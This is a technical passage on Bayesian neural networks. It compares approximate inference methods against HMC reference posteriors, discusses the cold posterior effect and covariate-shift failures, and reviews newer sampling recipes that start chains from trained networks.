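Agreement on the predicted class and total variation can give conflicting results. If HMC gives a scan a 52% chance of being benign and the faster method gives it 48%, the methods predict different classes, but the total variation is only 0.04. If the chances are 95% and 65%, they predict the same class, but the total variation is 0.30.

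Even a perfect method would not match a finite HMC run exactly, so the team compared one HMC chain with the average of the other two as a reference. The table gives the results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and for CIFAR-10-C, a version with blur, noise and other corruptions. Figures for the methods that need less computation are averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
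|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps and preconditioning | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 79.7% | 0.205 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
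| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Cyclical SGHMC repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, so that large steps move the chain to new regions and small steps sample within them. Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent of one another.

On ordinary images, a single network is 0.116 further from the reference than a second HMC chain. SGLD closes 69% of that gap, cyclical SGHMC 78%, the deep ensemble 65% and variational inference 47%. The two stochastic gradient samplers, SGLD and cyclical SGHMC, use a tiny fraction of the computation HMC needs.

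The remaining error is large enough to affect decisions. A total variation of 0.11 on a yes-or-no question could mean predicting a 16% chance of disease instead of 5%, which would change whether a patient is referred under the earlier 9% rule. Since 0.11 is an average over all test images, most of them easy, the error on difficult images is probably larger.

Comparing accuracy would not have revealed how often cyclical SGHMC and HMC disagree. Their accuracies are within 0.01 percentage points of each other, but they predict different classes for about 730 of the 10,000 test images.

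### Who came second to HMC

Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles beat both SGLD and SGHMC in total variation from HMC on CIFAR-10, but their table shows the opposite (0.115 for ensembles, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC, where lower is closer). The public record of the preprint shows no later revision that would settle the matter. In the abstract of the published conference version, they describe deep ensembles as similarly close to HMC as standard SGLD, but on their poster they state that the stochastic gradient samplers came closest, which matches the table. Standard SGLD's lead over the ensemble is small, however, and on corrupted images the ensemble agrees with HMC more often (79.3% against 78.0%).

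On ordinary images, the single network, the deep ensemble and variational inference were more confident than HMC. SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC, as expected from a sampler that spreads too widely, and cyclical SGHMC with preconditioning was slightly more confident. These two samplers matched HMC's overall pattern of confidence more closely than the ensemble did, but the ensemble was better calibrated. On corrupted images, where HMC does surprisingly badly, both samplers behaved more like the deep ensemble than like HMC.

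Both measures depend only on the averaged prediction, not on how much the individual networks disagree. If the three networks in the first section's example were replaced by three that all give 0.65, the agreement would be perfect and the total variation zero, although all the epistemic uncertainty would be gone. A hospital that uses disagreement to spot scans from an unfamiliar camera therefore learns little from this table about whether SGLD estimates that disagreement accurately.

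### Larger steps without the Metropolis test

Izmailov and colleagues also switched off the Metropolis test and increased HMC's step size, which isolates discretisation bias on a real network. The log-likelihood barely changed when the step size was up to ten times larger, but collapsed when it was fifty times larger.

This pattern fits the earlier Gaussian formula, $\sigma^2/(1 - h^2/4\sigma^2)$, in which the sampled variance grows without bound as the step size $h$ approaches $2\sigma$. If the narrowest direction of the posterior reached this limit at fifty times the original step size, its sampled variance would be 0.04% too large at the original step size and 4% too large at ten times that. If it reached the limit at twenty times the original step size, the variance at ten times would be 33% too large, but only in that direction.

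A step ten times larger needs only a tenth of the gradients, so the Metropolis test and the small steps it requires made the reference run use far more computation than its predictions needed. However, individual predictions can change while the log-likelihood stays the same, so the comparison would have been more convincing if it had measured total variation. It also used exact gradients, so it provides no evidence about gradient-noise bias.

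### Whether the reference run found the posterior

HMC's guarantee applies only to a chain that runs for long enough. Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with the R-hat statistic, which compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within a single chain. A value near 1 means that the chains sample the same region. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a film-review task. Most individual weights also had low values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

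Poor mixing in the weights need not affect the predictive distribution, because chains that settle in regions differing only by swapped neurons make identical predictions. It matters only if the chains disagree on the functions.

There is some evidence that the chains did not fully agree. The averages are as noisy as possible when every sampled network is certain of a single class. If the networks were all this certain and split evenly between two plausible classes for an image, the averages of 240 and 480 independent networks would differ by about 0.03, and by less if the split were uneven. An image would need about seven equally plausible classes to produce the observed gap of 0.074 by chance, and few images can be like that when accuracy is close to 90%. Successive networks in a chain must therefore resemble each other, or the chains must have settled on somewhat different functions. The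 R-hat threshold of 1.1 does not exclude this, because it allows the chains' averages to vary as much as averages of about ten independent networks.

Part of the distance between SGLD and HMC may therefore come from error in the HMC reference. We can't tell how much, because we don't know the direction of that error.

Lucius Bushnaq raises a broader objection in the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Bushnaq finds it implausible that exact Bayesian updating would generalise worse than ordinary training, and suspects that the chains jump rapidly between regions without spending more time in the larger ones. Checking that predictions mix well would not reveal this problem, because regions of weight space with very different volumes can correspond to similar functions.

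The first part of the objection does not fit the data, since HMC beat ordinary training by six percentage points on the uncorrupted test images and fell behind only on corrupted ones. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful, because a chain with the Metropolis test that moved freely between regions would visit them in the right proportions. If the chains fail, it is more likely because they cross between regions too rarely. But Bushnaq is right that R-hat for predictions cannot rule out a large region that none of the three chains entered.

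Izmailov and colleagues concede that a sampler can always miss regions that hold most of the posterior, and write that they chose long paths and several long chains to make this as unlikely as possible. They conclude that "in the space of predictions we cannot find evidence of non-mixing". This makes it reasonable to rank methods whose distances from the reference differ widely, such as cyclical SGHMC and variational inference. A difference of 0.005, like the one between SGLD and the deep ensemble, is much harder to interpret.

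The network is also small. Even a ResNet-18 has about 40 times as many weights, so the comparison does not show whether the samplers' errors grow, shrink or stay the same at that size.

### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

The same group then ran a contest based on this comparison at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Entrants had to match HMC's predictions, whether or not those predictions were accurate. The organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), describes two tracks. Results on CIFAR-10 alone decided the winners of the light track, while the extended track included medical images (MedMNIST) and regression problems from the UCI-Gap collection. The organisers scored image predictions by agreement and total variation, and regression predictions by a Wasserstein distance between the predicted distributions.

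The CIFAR-10 part was deliberately difficult. Delaunoy and Louppe (2022), whose entry won a prize, report in *SAE* that 20% of its test images were clean and 80% had corruption at level 4 of 5. It used a small five-layer network instead of a ResNet. The scores therefore can't be compared with the clean-image columns in the earlier table.

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the three highest-scoring entries:

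| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | UCI-Gap distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensembles | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

Multi-IVON, which won both tracks, is a form of variational inference. It learns a variance for each weight with about as much computation as ordinary training, and the entry combined several separate runs. Multi-SWAG also combines several runs, and fits a Gaussian to the weights that each run passes through near the end of training. The Multi-SWAG entry in the competition was trained with SGLD.

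Delaunoy and Louppe's method starts from anchored ensembles, in which a penalty pulls each network's weights towards an anchor drawn at random from the prior. The trained networks then approximately follow the posterior. Because training every network from scratch takes a lot of computation, Delaunoy and Louppe move the anchor a little at a time and continue training from the previous solution, which takes only two epochs per network on the image problems. In 10,000 epochs, one can train 100 ordinary anchored networks or 4,510 sequential ones.

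Experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 separate random error from bias. Going from 10 to 100 ordinary anchored networks reduced the total variation distance to HMC only from 0.201 to 0.199, so almost none of the remaining error came from having too few networks. The sequential version improved from 0.176 to 0.133 with the same tenfold increase in computation. That is still worse than the 0.110 that Izmailov and colleagues report for SGLD, which used more epochs. On film reviews, ordinary anchored ensembles were closer to HMC than the sequential version at 10,000 epochs (0.086 against 0.099).

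Wilson, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, note that all the winning entries among hundreds of submissions covered several separate regions of the posterior, and conclude that such coverage is especially important. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that a user who can compute only 10 to 100 networks gains most from networks that represent different functions, and that networks from the same region tend to make nearly the same predictions. They add that the networks need not be draws from the posterior. On a small regression problem, they compared predictions with a reference from ten HMC chains. Adding members to a deep ensemble brought its predictions much closer to the reference, while adding samples from a variational approximation around one solution hardly helped.

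In the 2021 study, however, a single long HMC chain represented the posterior about as well as several shorter ones, so a chain that travels far enough can reach many different functions without being restarted. Exploring several regions may help most with methods that stay close to where they start.

As in any contest with a reference, a winning score in the competition shows only closeness to that reference, here a particular set of HMC networks. No score has been published for a second HMC run on the competition's CIFAR-10 task, so we don't know how close an entry could have come. For the ResNet-20 on corrupted images, even one HMC chain was 0.133 from the others.

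### References since 2021

No later study appears to have replaced the 2021 figures for an image network of that size. In July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still cited the 2021 study as the source of a gold-standard reference posterior. More recent comparisons use HMC or NUTS on other problems, often with much smaller networks, and several show that an exact algorithm does not guarantee a good reference.

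Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran HMC and NUTS on small regression networks, with up to twelve chains and 8,000 samples per chain. They first checked whether each chain predicted better than a linear model, as any useful neural network should. HMC with fixed settings beat the linear model in only 1% of experiments. NUTS did much better with the bounded tanh activation, but with ReLU, the common activation that outputs zero for negative inputs, many chains got stuck near their starting points almost immediately. For networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, none of the ReLU chains and only about a third of the tanh chains beat the linear model on some datasets. Warm-up phases of up to 100,000 steps almost never helped.

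In that study, averaging only the chains that beat the linear model gave better predictions than a deep ensemble on all six datasets. This selection has no basis in Bayes' rule, so the combined result is not a clean reference for the posterior. The team's practical solution was to start each chain from a trained member of a deep ensemble. This puts the chains in good regions but does not establish that those regions are represented in the right proportions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses HMC as its standard for judging variational inference and ensembles, provided that HMC has enough samples and a well-tuned simulation. The failures in the 2024 study show how much this condition matters.

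Some researchers now claim less for their reference samples. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a single NUTS chain as its baseline. The chain showed no numerical errors, but the paper warns that the samples describe only the region around one solution and should not be treated as the true posterior. The chain is therefore a fair standard for another method that explores the same region, and the paper takes its single-network baseline from that region too.

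Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, try to reduce the computation needed for the reference in networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of weights. They first fit the whole network with variational inference and measure how strongly each weight affects the uncertainty of the predictions. They then run HMC on the influential weights and fix the rest at their average values. The result is exact only for the influential weights given those fixed values. It omits any uncertainty that the other weights would add, alone or in combination, and the method assumes this uncertainty is small.

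Thiagarajan and colleagues report that variational inference tends to overestimate uncertainty compared with HMC, and that its uncertainty often does not increase where data are sparse. In the 2021 study, variational inference was more confident than HMC on CIFAR-10, and in Wilson and Izmailov's regression example it was overconfident between clusters of data. The direction of its error depends on the problem, so a user cannot correct for it by widening or narrowing every prediction.

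In their workshop paper *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2025) ran samplers with far larger budgets than earlier studies and examined the resulting approximate posteriors. They argue that a sampler's tendency to stay in one region of weight space is not inherently a disadvantage. If this holds generally, a chain that never leaves its region could still give useful uncertainty estimates, and a reference run would not need to visit every region to be informative.

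## Cases where the exact posterior predicts worse

Bias is a reason to distrust a sampler only if the exact posterior predicts well. Two findings cast doubt on whether it does for neural networks. Many researchers get better predictions by deliberately sampling from a distribution narrower than the posterior. On corrupted images, the near-exact HMC run used as the reference in the last section classified fewer images correctly than the biased samplers did.

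### Sampling at a low temperature

A tempered posterior raises the posterior to a power set by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\,\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Researchers call it a cold posterior when $T < 1$. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as copying every training example ten times and, if the prior is Gaussian, dividing its variance by ten. A Gaussian posterior keeps its centre while its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so at $T = 0.01$ the error bars are a tenth as wide. As the temperature approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the most probable weights.

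SGLD samples at temperature $T$ if the variance of its injected noise is multiplied by $T$, so it is easy to change the temperature by mistake. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) describe two such cases in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* The paper that proposed preconditioned SGLD used a temperature of $1/\sqrt{N}$ because of an implementation error, and the original code for cyclical SGHMC also tempered its samples inadvertently. With 50,000 training examples, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.0045, which makes a Gaussian posterior's error bars about a fifteenth of their proper width. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network performed well at a temperature of 1.

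Their own experiments gave the same result. A ResNet-20 sampled at $T = 1$ reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a single network trained normally reached 92.2%. Accuracy and log predictive density both improved markedly below a temperature of 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the combined predictions of the sampled networks were better than those of the single network. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Researchers now call this improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

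If the prior and likelihood describe how the data arose, the exact posterior gives the best expected predictions. So if cooling the posterior improves predictions, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

### Errors in the sampling

A sampler's own bias can make cooling look helpful. At temperature $T$, the variance on which SGLD settles for a Gaussian posterior becomes

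$$v = s\;\frac{T + \epsilon V/4}{1 - \epsilon/(4s)}.$$

In the earlier example with $s = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $V = 25$, the sampler's variance was 1.67 at $T = 1$. It exactly matches the posterior variance at $T = 0.35$. A user who tuned the temperature might conclude that the posterior was too wide, when the sampler had added the extra variance.

Wenzel and colleagues tried to rule this out. They compared the momentum of each group of weights with the distribution it should have, and on the image network 98.9% of the checks fell within the 99% range. This is good evidence that the chain moves at the right temperature from step to step, but only weak evidence that it has reached all the regions it should. The sampler also agreed with HMC on tiny networks with ten neurons per layer, using data the team had generated so that $T = 1$ would be best. That test used exact gradients, so it did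 not cover gradient noise. On the real image task, a temperature below 1 predicted better than $T = 1$ at every minibatch size from 32 to 256, and it still did when they extrapolated to infinitely many samples.

Izmailov and colleagues, however, ran HMC on the film reviews at temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and got the best accuracy and log predictive density at $T = 1$. They also reran the earlier team's code on this task with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$, compared with the 81% the earlier paper had reported. On CIFAR-10, the same code did reproduce the cold posterior effect, and they looked for the cause there.

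### Data augmentation

The image experiments used data augmentation, with random flips and shifts of each photograph. Izmailov and colleagues switched it on and off, and did the same with batch normalisation by swapping it for a method that treats each image separately:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | Negative log-likelihood, $T = 1$ | Negative log-likelihood, $T = 0.1$ |
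|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped by about four points with augmentation and hurt without it, regardless of normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test and called it slightly inconclusive. With neither augmentation nor batch normalisation, cooling to a temperature of about 0.02 raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.8% and left the log-likelihood unchanged. The two teams' results differ on whether cooling without augmentation helps slightly or hurts, but neither team found a large gain.

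Data augmentation changes the likelihood. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.1 on its mirror image. If the flip is random, the probability of the label is the average, 0.5. Ordinary training averages the log probabilities instead, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3, so it penalises networks that treat the two versions differently.

It is also unclear how much evidence the extra copies provide. Izmailov and colleagues argue that augmentation increases the amount of data the model observes, so the posterior should be narrower and a lower temperature may be reasonable. Wenzel and colleagues had concluded from their own analysis that the dataset size should stay as it is. A more careful likelihood does not settle the question either. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin,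 2026) cites 2022 work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the cold posterior effect persisted under a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors greatly overestimate the noise in the labels of benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, where nearly every label is right. If a training photograph is labelled "cat", a network that gives "cat" a probability of 99% has a likelihood only 1.24 times that of a network that gives it 80%, so this one example barely favours the first network. At a temperature of 0.1 the ratio rises to 8.4. Someone who trusts the labels would want this stronger preference, because relabelling the same photograph would teach them almost nothing.

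"Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty" shows that in Gaussian process regression, which puts the prior directly on functions, every positive temperature gives a valid posterior under some modified prior, so tuning the temperature is a way of tuning the prior. Classification has no such exact equivalence, but the paper suggests that a cold posterior may often express people's real beliefs better.

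The way people build datasets is another reason. Cheng and colleagues note that collecting, filtering and cleaning shape image datasets, and they list *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), by Laurence Aitchison, among the works that trace the effect to the likelihood. Suppose that curators show each photograph to three people and keep it only if all three choose the same label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of $p$, the probability that three independent annotators all answer "cat" is $p^3$. The log-likelihood is then three times the usual one, which is equivalent to tempering the likelihood at $T = 1/3$.

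Wenzel and colleagues noticed that a tempered likelihood is a proper probability model if one adds an extra outcome to absorb the leftover probability. They rejected this as un-Bayesian because they thought the extra outcome could never occur. With curated data it does occur, when annotators disagree about a photograph and the curators discard it.

### Priors

The remaining possible cause is the prior. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from the standard Gaussian prior, each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, which is implausible for a photograph classifier. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. According to Cheng and colleagues, Fortuin and others found in 2022 that priors with heavier tails improved predictions and weakened the effect with a stochastic gradient sampler, but that the choice of prior made little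 difference with mean-field variational inference.

*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), by Marek and colleagues, examines whether a prior can produce the same predictions as cooling. Such a prior would replace an unexplained adjustment with a stated assumption. With HMC on the film reviews, though, the shape of the prior on the weights mattered little, and accuracy ranged from 86.3% to 86.9% across the three priors that Izmailov and colleagues compared.

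### Where the dispute stands

Sommer and Rügamer now treat the belief that cold posteriors are needed as one of the misconceptions that hold sampling back. Citing Bachmann et al. (2022) and Kapoor et al. (2022), they attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and see no flaw in the posterior itself.

The most recent experiments, from November 2026, show that augmentation cannot be the only cause of the effect. Cheng and colleagues left out augmentation and ran seven approximate methods with four priors at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The effect was pronounced for mean-field variational inference, mixed for the Laplace approximation (which fits a Gaussian around one trained network), and weak for ensembles whose members repel one another. Changing the prior made little difference.

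One suggested explanation for why cooling helps variational inference comes from *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), by Odgers and colleagues. The approximation makes the weights vary too little but the predictions vary too much, and cooling partly corrects the predictions. In that case, the improvement comes from correcting an error in the approximation and is not evidence against the exact posterior.

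Cheng and colleagues did not test any stochastic gradient samplers, had a small tuning budget, and chose settings by validation accuracy. For samplers, the best evidence is still the 2021 work, which suggests that a temperature of 1 is close to optimal when the likelihood is clean. But it is not necessarily the best choice in practice, since the highest accuracy in the table above, 91.1%, came from combining augmentation and cooling, while the full HMC run reached 89.6% with neither.

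### Accuracy on corrupted images

Unlike cooling, the second finding concerns test data that differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which has 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The HMC run averaged 70.9% accuracy, slightly below a single network with ordinary training (71.0%). Deep ensembles reached 77.0% and SGLD 78.8%. The samplers that resembled HMC more closely tended to do worse than SGLD. Cyclical SGHMC, whose predictions were nearest to HMC's, scored 76.4%, and its preconditioned version 73.4%. The team suggested that good results on corrupted data may indicate a poor approximation to the posterior.

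Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why the exact posterior can predict worse when the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. The MNIST images of handwritten digits all have black corners, which the network receives as zeros. The weights attached to a corner pixel are always multiplied by zero, so they never affect the likelihood, and their posterior is identical to their prior. Every sampled network therefore has random weights there, which pass noise on to the rest of the network when it lights up a corner at test time. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls these weights to zero, so the trained network ignores the corners.

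The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the input pixels is constant across the training set, even if no single pixel is. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, the relevant sums are those within each small patch. Random noise breaks these patterns but shifting the whole image does not, which fits the finding that HMC did well on shifted digits and badly on noisy ones. Adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least also lowered HMC's accuracy, but hardly affected ordinary training.

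Less data leaves more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and ordinary training reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

### A linear example

Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 on each weight. There are 100 training examples, half with $x_1 = 1$ and half with $x_1 = -1$, and $x_2$ is always zero. The measurement noise has variance 1, and the best-fitting value of $w_1$ is 0.8. The posterior for $w_1$ then has mean $80/101 = 0.79$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.10$. The data give no information about $w_2$, which keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

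At the familiar input $(1, 0)$ the prediction is 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At $(1, 3)$ the mean is still 0.79, but the standard deviation is 3.0. The most probable weights also predict 0.79 at both inputs, but they give no uncertainty estimate to show that the second input is new. In a linear model, the exact posterior loses no accuracy and adds a wide, arguably justified error bar.

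The mean changes once the sum passes through a neuron that outputs zero for negative values. Suppose the two weights feed such a neuron and keep the same posterior. At $(1, 3)$ the sampled sums scatter widely around 0.79. The neuron sets the negative sums to zero and keeps the positive ones, so its average output is 1.63, about twice the output from the most probable weights. In a network, later layers receive thousands of such distorted values, and the predicted class can change.

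Cooling to $T = 0.01$ shrinks the standard deviation of $w_2$ to 0.1 and that of its contribution at $(1, 3)$ to 0.3. This agrees with the result on noisy digits, where HMC at a very low temperature matched ordinary training. But in the later study by Izmailov and colleagues, cooling hurt accuracy on digits with changed brightness or added stripes, and brought no significant gain on average.

### Why cheaper methods escape, and two new priors

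Ordinary training gives every member of a deep ensemble small weights in the directions that the training data don't constrain. Mean-field variational inference treats weights as independent, so it cannot represent one combination of weights varying freely while other combinations stay fixed. Unconstrained directions therefore harm its predictions only when a single pixel is always zero in the training data. On digits with heavy random noise, a fully connected network classified 70.6% correctly with ordinary training, 62.5% with variational inference and 43.2% with HMC.

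Nobody has established why SGLD avoids this problem. Its asymptotic bias is not an obvious explanation, because there is no gradient noise in directions where the data have no influence. A long chain with small steps therefore samples almost exactly from the prior in those directions, as HMC does. Exploration error could be the cause, since a chain that started with small weights and had not yet spread out would be more robust, but neither study tested this.

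Izmailov and colleagues propose changing the prior so that it no longer allows large weights where the inputs never vary. Their EmpCov prior gives the first layer's weights the covariance

$$\alpha \Sigma + \varepsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. In the linear example $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ has variance 0, so with $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the prior for $w_1$ hardly changes, while $w_2$ gets a standard deviation of 0.01. At $(1, 3)$ the standard deviation of the prediction drops from 3.0 to 0.10. The method uses the training inputs but not their labels.

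With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On noisy digits, a convolutional network improved from 32.7% to 58.3%. The prior did not help much with fog or brightness, which shift the average pixel value. For those, the team added a prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero, so a uniform shift has little effect. Some gaps remained, such as on images with altered contrast.

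The drawback of the new prior is that it replaces a vague assumption with a definite one, that inputs which never varied in training don't matter. In the linear example, the error bar at $(1, 3)$ is now narrow, so it no longer shows that the point is unfamiliar. If $x_2$ turned out to matter, that error bar would be wrong.

### What a better score can mean

A temperature below 1 changes the target distribution, so anyone who reports uncertainty from a cold posterior should say so. Otherwise readers will assume the error bar follows from the stated prior and data, when it reflects a dataset several times larger. Comparing a cold sampler with HMC at $T = 1$ also mixes the sampler's error with the effect of changing the target.

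A temperature tuned on one kind of data can be wrong for another. Suppose that ten very similar retina scans are each labelled by one doctor, eight as benign and two as diseased. With a flat prior, the posterior for the share of benign scans has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. At $T = 0.1$ the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.04, as if there were a hundred labels in the same proportions. That may suit photographs that several people would label identically, but doctors often do disagree about scans, and the cold posterior would then understate the uncertainty that remains after ten labels.

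A biased sampler's advantage under one kind of shift may vanish under another. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on digits in which ten added pixels indicated the class, then tested them on digits without that clue. HMC with the standard prior, which had done so badly on noisy images, beat ordinary training with both architectures. With a fully connected network it was also more accurate than the deep ensemble (90.8% against 88.7%), but with a convolutional network it was less accurate (64.3% against 73.0%). The EmpCov prior, which had improved HMC's results on noisy images, lowered the fully connected network's accuracy to 87.0%. The ten added pixels varied strongly in the training images, so the EmpCov prior allowed them large weights.

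## Results on held-out data and in applied work

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good score is evidence mainly about familiar cases. On such cases, samplers have improved a great deal since 2021. Two groups have reported better scores than deep ensembles on networks with about a million weights or more, with sampling that took one to three times as long as ordinary training. Much of the progress comes from where the chains start.

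### Starting from trained networks

A chain that starts from a random draw from the prior first has to find weights that fit the data, and many chains never do. The usual method now is to train a deep ensemble in the ordinary way and start a separate chain from each member, so that the chains begin with weights that fit the data. Each chain discards the networks from a warm-up period and then records networks at intervals. The final prediction averages the predictions of all the recorded networks across all chains. The chains do not communicate, so each can run on its own processor.

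*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) built this recipe around the microcanonical sampler, with exact gradients and no Metropolis test. The sampler's initial step size is the learning rate of the training run, because the standard choice is far too large for a network. Each chain takes 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 steps of sampling, from which the team keeps every tenth or hundredth network. Each step needs two gradients, so a chain needs 120,000. NUTS needed about 1.1 million in the same experiments, because it nearly always reached its default limit of 1,024 gradients per sample.

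In 2026 Sommer and colleagues adapted the recipe to minibatches. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, they ran eight chains of 15,000 steps on minibatches of 512, or about 150 passes through the data per chain. The HMC reference run of 2021 needed about 70,000 passes for each recorded network. Sampling took about 10% longer than training the starting networks for the image classifier, and 2.6 times as long for a small language model.

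Paulin and colleagues start their chains from an average of the weights over the last few epochs of training. Such averages tend to lie in flatter parts of the loss surface, where a sampler can take longer steps. On an image classifier, the largest curvature of the log posterior reached 30 million at random weights and was far lower near these averages. Their standard schedule has 15 epochs of training, five of averaging and 40 of sampling, and they discard the first ten sampling epochs.

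Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, studied how many chains are needed. On a small regression network and a convolutional image classifier, the log predictive density levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. They take this as a sign that sampling can recover an approximate posterior in practice. That conclusion seems too generous, because levelling off only means that another chain from the same kind of starting point adds little. If ordinary training never reaches some region of the posterior, every chain may miss it.

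They also suggest why larger networks may be easier to sample. If all the hidden neurons in a ReLU network are inactive, the chain has no gradient to follow. In a network with one hidden layer, a single positive input and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, the chance that all are inactive is one in four with two neurons and one in 65,536 with 16.

### Small networks with exact gradients

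Sommer and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on six regression datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The NUTS chains also started from trained networks. The table gives log predictive density, which can be positive for numerical outcomes because a probability density can exceed 1. The sampling times do not include training time.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | NUTS chains | Microcanonical chains | Training (min) | NUTS sampling (min) | Microcanonical sampling (min) |
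|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| Bike sharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 |
| Concrete | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The difference between two of these scores is the logarithm of a ratio of densities. On geometric average, the microcanonical chains gave the true values 29% more density than the deep ensemble did on the bike-sharing data, and 2.9 times as much on the energy data. Their lead over NUTS on the bike-sharing data was only 2%. NUTS may have trailed despite having no asymptotic bias because chains that keep hitting their path limit have probably not travelled far. Better predictions also do not show that a sampler is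 closer to the posterior.

The gains were smaller for classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a network with 61,706 weights reached 91.8% accuracy with the deep ensemble and 92.5% with the chains, which also assigned about 1% more probability to the right answers. On film reviews, one model with 68,448 weights had the same log predictive density with both methods (−0.544) and almost the same accuracy. Another model, which used pretrained word representations, had a log predictive density of −0.562 with the ensemble and −0.481 with the chains.

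Single-chain performance also varied. With a network of 61,706 weights, one chain on Fashion-MNIST did about as well as the whole deep ensemble. With 7,452 weights, single chains averaged only 76.7% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the deep ensemble and 88.5% for the chains combined. On the airfoil data, Sommer and Rügamer report that a deep ensemble needed 35 members and a longer run to match one chain.

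Minibatches cost some of this gain. On three of the same datasets, with a third hidden layer, Sommer and colleagues compared exact gradients with minibatches of 256 in the preconditioned version of the sampler:

| Dataset | Exact gradients | Minibatches, same number of steps | Minibatches, same number of data passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.665 | 0.438 | 0.633 |
| Bike sharing | 0.226 | 0.185 | 0.221 |
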